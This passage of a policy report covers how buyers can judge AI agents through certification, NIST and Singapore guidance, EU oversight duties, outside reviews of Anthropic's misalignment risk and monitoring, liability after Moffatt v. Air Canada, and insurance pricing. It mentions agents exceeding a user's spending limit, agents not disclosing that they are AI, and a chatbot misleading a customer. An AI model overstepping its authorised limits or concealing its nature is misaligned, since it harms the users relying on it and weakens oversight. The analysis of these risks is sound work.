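The seller chooses and pays the auditor in this arrangement, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. How much that matters depends on how many bad agents the auditor certifies. Suppose half of all agents on sale are good enough for the shop, and 90% of the good ones get a certificate. If 60% of the bad ones also get one, a certified agent has only a 60% chance of being good. If 10% of them do, the chance is 90%.

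A buyer might ask how many applicants fail certification, but the answer is hard to interpret. A high pass rate could mean that auditors are lenient, or that sellers fixed their agents before the final test. Sensiba, an audit firm that offers AIUC-1 certification, says it identifies gaps at the start and draws up a plan to close them.

### Government guidance and the EU's delayed duty

Governments have mostly produced guidance so far, and nobody checks an agent against it before it goes on sale. The US standards agency NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), it covers industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. NIST was still collecting views that spring, with deadlines for public comments in March and April 2026 (Pillsbury, 2026). A seller who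 advertises an agent as "aligned with NIST" because of this initiative should have to say which document that means and who checked the agent against it.

Singapore went further with a framework written specifically for agents, launched on 22 January 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) sets out its four parts, which translate easily to the shop:

- **Assess and limit the risks in advance.** The shop caps refunds and gives the agent no access to card details.
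- **Make people meaningfully accountable.** A named employee can overturn the agent's decisions and has time to do it.
- **Use technical controls and processes.** The shop tests the agent before launch and logs its work afterwards.
- **Enable users to act responsibly.** Staff know what the agent can do and where it tends to fail.

Compliance with Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they buy from others (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). Singapore revised the framework on 20 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). Small firms will mainly find it useful as a free checklist.

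Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine proposes. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

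Those duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A refund agent or a flight-booking assistant would probably not count as high-risk in either category, so the duties will not cover most of the delegation discussed in this report, even after 2028.

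Where the duty does apply, it will guarantee that somebody can intervene, but not that they will. Yan's participants could refuse every overreaching action, yet they approved about 40% of them when each action needed their approval. To find out whether oversight works, a regulator would need something like the shop's test with planted errors, as well as a description of the stop button.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

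The best-informed outside checks concern the companies that build the models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

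That conclusion gives the shop almost no help with refunds, because evaluators look for rare, enormous losses and the shop mostly needs to know about frequent small ones. An agent that is too limited to cause a catastrophe may, for the same reason, be unable to settle a dispute over a damaged kettle. Conversely, a future model might handle every refund correctly while its developer had no good evidence about what it would do with access to a power grid.

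In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report. This matters to business customers who rely on a developer to notice misbehaving agents.

In November, METR published a second set of findings, on whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR had seen much more than it had for the first set, and Anthropic also removed more before publication.

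| | October review of misalignment | November assessment of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's rights before publication | To veto the review or redact any part | To redact any non-public information |
| What happened | No redactions, and no change to the conclusions | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

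In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is plausible, and METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what kind of evidence was missing. But outside readers have to trust METR's judgement, because much of the basis for it has been redacted. Giving evaluators deeper access seems to inform them better while reducing the share of their evidence that the public can see.

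In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used its freedom to disagree. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic had announced a more permanent arrangement with METR on 15 October, five days before the first of these reviews came out, but that review was done without the new access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes employee-like access for a METR team, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes but can require some redactions. Its conditions for independence include that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend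 on it financially. OpenAI made similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, its people are socially close to the people they evaluate, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

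The essay came out a month before the October review, and METR's criticisms since then are some evidence that those ties have not silenced it. The point about authority still stands, because a bank examiner works for a government that can penalise the bank, while METR can only call a report inadequate and rely on readers to react.

Ordinary buyers still benefit if this works, because almost all of the 30 agents in the Index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A hidden fault in one family would affect many products at once, and a shop could not find it by testing how its agent handles refunds.

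### Who pays when an agent is wrong

The best-known ruling on a company's automated assistant concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page stating that they could not claim the reduction after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the week, but Air Canada refused.

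In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. That required showing that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

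Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, and $812.02 with interest and fees. (His sums contain two slips of $10, both in the airline's favour, so the damages appear to be $20 too low. People who review an agent's mistakes make mistakes too.)

So if the shop's agent wrongly promises a customer a refund, the shop is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the agent. But this famous case has limits. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and, as Business Law Today notes, is not a court decision. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract with passengers but never supplied the relevant pages, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether careful small print could have protected it. And the chatbot only gave information and did not buy, cancel or refund anything.

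The traveller's position is different again, because their assistant acts for them, not the airline. Suppose it buys a $900 ticket after being told to spend no more than $300. The airline made no false statement and received what looked like an ordinary order with a valid card. The traveller would have to take the matter up with the card company or the assistant's maker, and *Moffatt* does not settle whether either has to pay.

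Sellers may not know that an agent placed the order. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI, and they report that Amazon threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its requests to websites, which lets a site verify which agent sent them. But a dispute over the $900 ticket would depend on whether the user agreed to that flight at that price, which the signature doesn't prove.

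So the traveller should keep the original instruction and any confirmation the assistant showed before paying. A $300 limit on the card is more useful than either, because it stops the purchase, while those records only help to dispute it afterwards.

The shop may also owe the customer money for a mistake that its supplier's software caused. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as a joint product, in which the platform's provider can't foresee every use and the business can't inspect the model. Whether the shop can recover its loss from the supplier will depend largely on their contract. Before launch, the shop should read the contract to find out who would bear the $8,000 loss if the agent paid 40 wrong refunds overnight.

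### What an insurance price can reveal

Insurance could help with that question and, in principle, inform buyers too. An insurer that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to find out how often they happen. In the same podcast, AIUC's co-founder and the auditor argue that linking certification to insurance through Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share risks, gives the tester something to lose. The argument is sound if the tester also pays when the agent fails, but if separate insurers pay the claims, a lenient tester loses only reputation and future business.

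The price of insurance might help the shop estimate the expected loss in the decision rule. Suppose an insurer charges $1,200 a year to cover wrong payments by the refund agent and expects to pay out 60% of that in claims. It then expects $720 of covered losses a year, or 20 cents for each of the year's 3,600 requests.

The figure is a poor estimate because it leaves out losses below the excess (the part of each claim that the shop must pay), whatever the policy excludes, and probably the customers whom the agent wrongly refused, since many of them will never claim. The insurer also has less to work with than a car insurer, which has decades of accident data and knows how many cars were on the road. Incident reports about agents rarely include the number of tasks. Early prices may reflect caution or competition more than measured risk.

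The shop can test whether the premium reflects the agent's risk by asking the insurer what would change it. If the shop would pay the same for an agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong as for one that gets 5% wrong, the premium contains no information about that difference. If the premium would fall if staff must approve payments above $100, the insurer has at least formed a view about which controls matter.

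The shop should also get a written answer on whether the policy covers an agent's authorised but mistaken payments, as well as theft by an attacker, and whether cover continues if the agent's model changes. Staff may check less carefully once an insurer pays for their mistakes. An excess on each claim leaves the shop to pay part of the loss.

### Whether liability can replace the user's judgement

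Some would say non-experts shouldn't have to judge agents at all. Most people can't assess the brakes on a car, so they rely on the manufacturer having to pay if the brakes fail. If makers and operators had to pay for the losses their agents cause, they would have a strong reason to make the agents reliable, and they know far more than users about how to do it. Others object that liability only transfers money after the harm has happened.

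The decision rule can be used to calculate how much compensation would make delegation worthwhile. For the $5,000 trip with the weaker check, 2% of bookings end in an error that the traveller misses. Delegating saves $25, or $24.70 after expected repairs. The traveller could therefore bear about $1,235 of each such loss (24.70 ÷ 0.02) and would need to recover about 75% of the $5,000, after the cost of claiming. A guarantee that paid promptly and in full would make delegation sensible without any improvement in the agent or the check. A 60% chance of recovering everything would not be enough, because the expected loss would still be about $40, which is more than the $24.70 saved.

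Moffatt's claim illustrates how far real redress is from such a guarantee. The decision came almost 15 months after the first application. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, filled in the forms, supplied a death certificate and argued the case without a lawyer, to recover less than $1,000. Many people would have given up or never taken the screenshot.

When people give up on their claims, liability also loses its effect on the company. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 100 valid claims of $60 each, so customers lose $6,000. If only five of them pursue the matter and win, the shop pays $300, or 5% of the loss, even though the law makes it liable for all of it. If the shop considered only its own costs, it would not spend $1,000 on a better agent, even though that would save its customers $6,000.

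Still, liability can help prevent later harm, even though it applies only after someone has been harmed. When Moffatt complained, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. This was a year before the ruling, so a complaint can protect later customers while the first is still waiting for money. Liability is also the main protection for people who never chose the agent. A customer denied a refund by an agent can't set its spending cap, read its log or pick a better model, however good their judgement.

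On balance, liability can relieve users of much of their job when a loss is financial, easy to notice and prove, and large enough to be worth claiming, and the company responsible can pay. A duplicate hotel charge meets these conditions, but a private message sent to the wrong person doesn't, because payment can't take it back. Missing a cheaper flight doesn't meet them either if the traveller never learns about it.

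Companies that run agents can enlarge the first group by making claims easier. If the shop tells every refused customer that an agent made the decision, gives the reason and offers human review, perhaps 50 of the 100 wrongly refused customers would come forward instead of five. The shop would then pay $3,000 plus the cost of the reviews, and the $1,000 improvement would look cheap by comparison.
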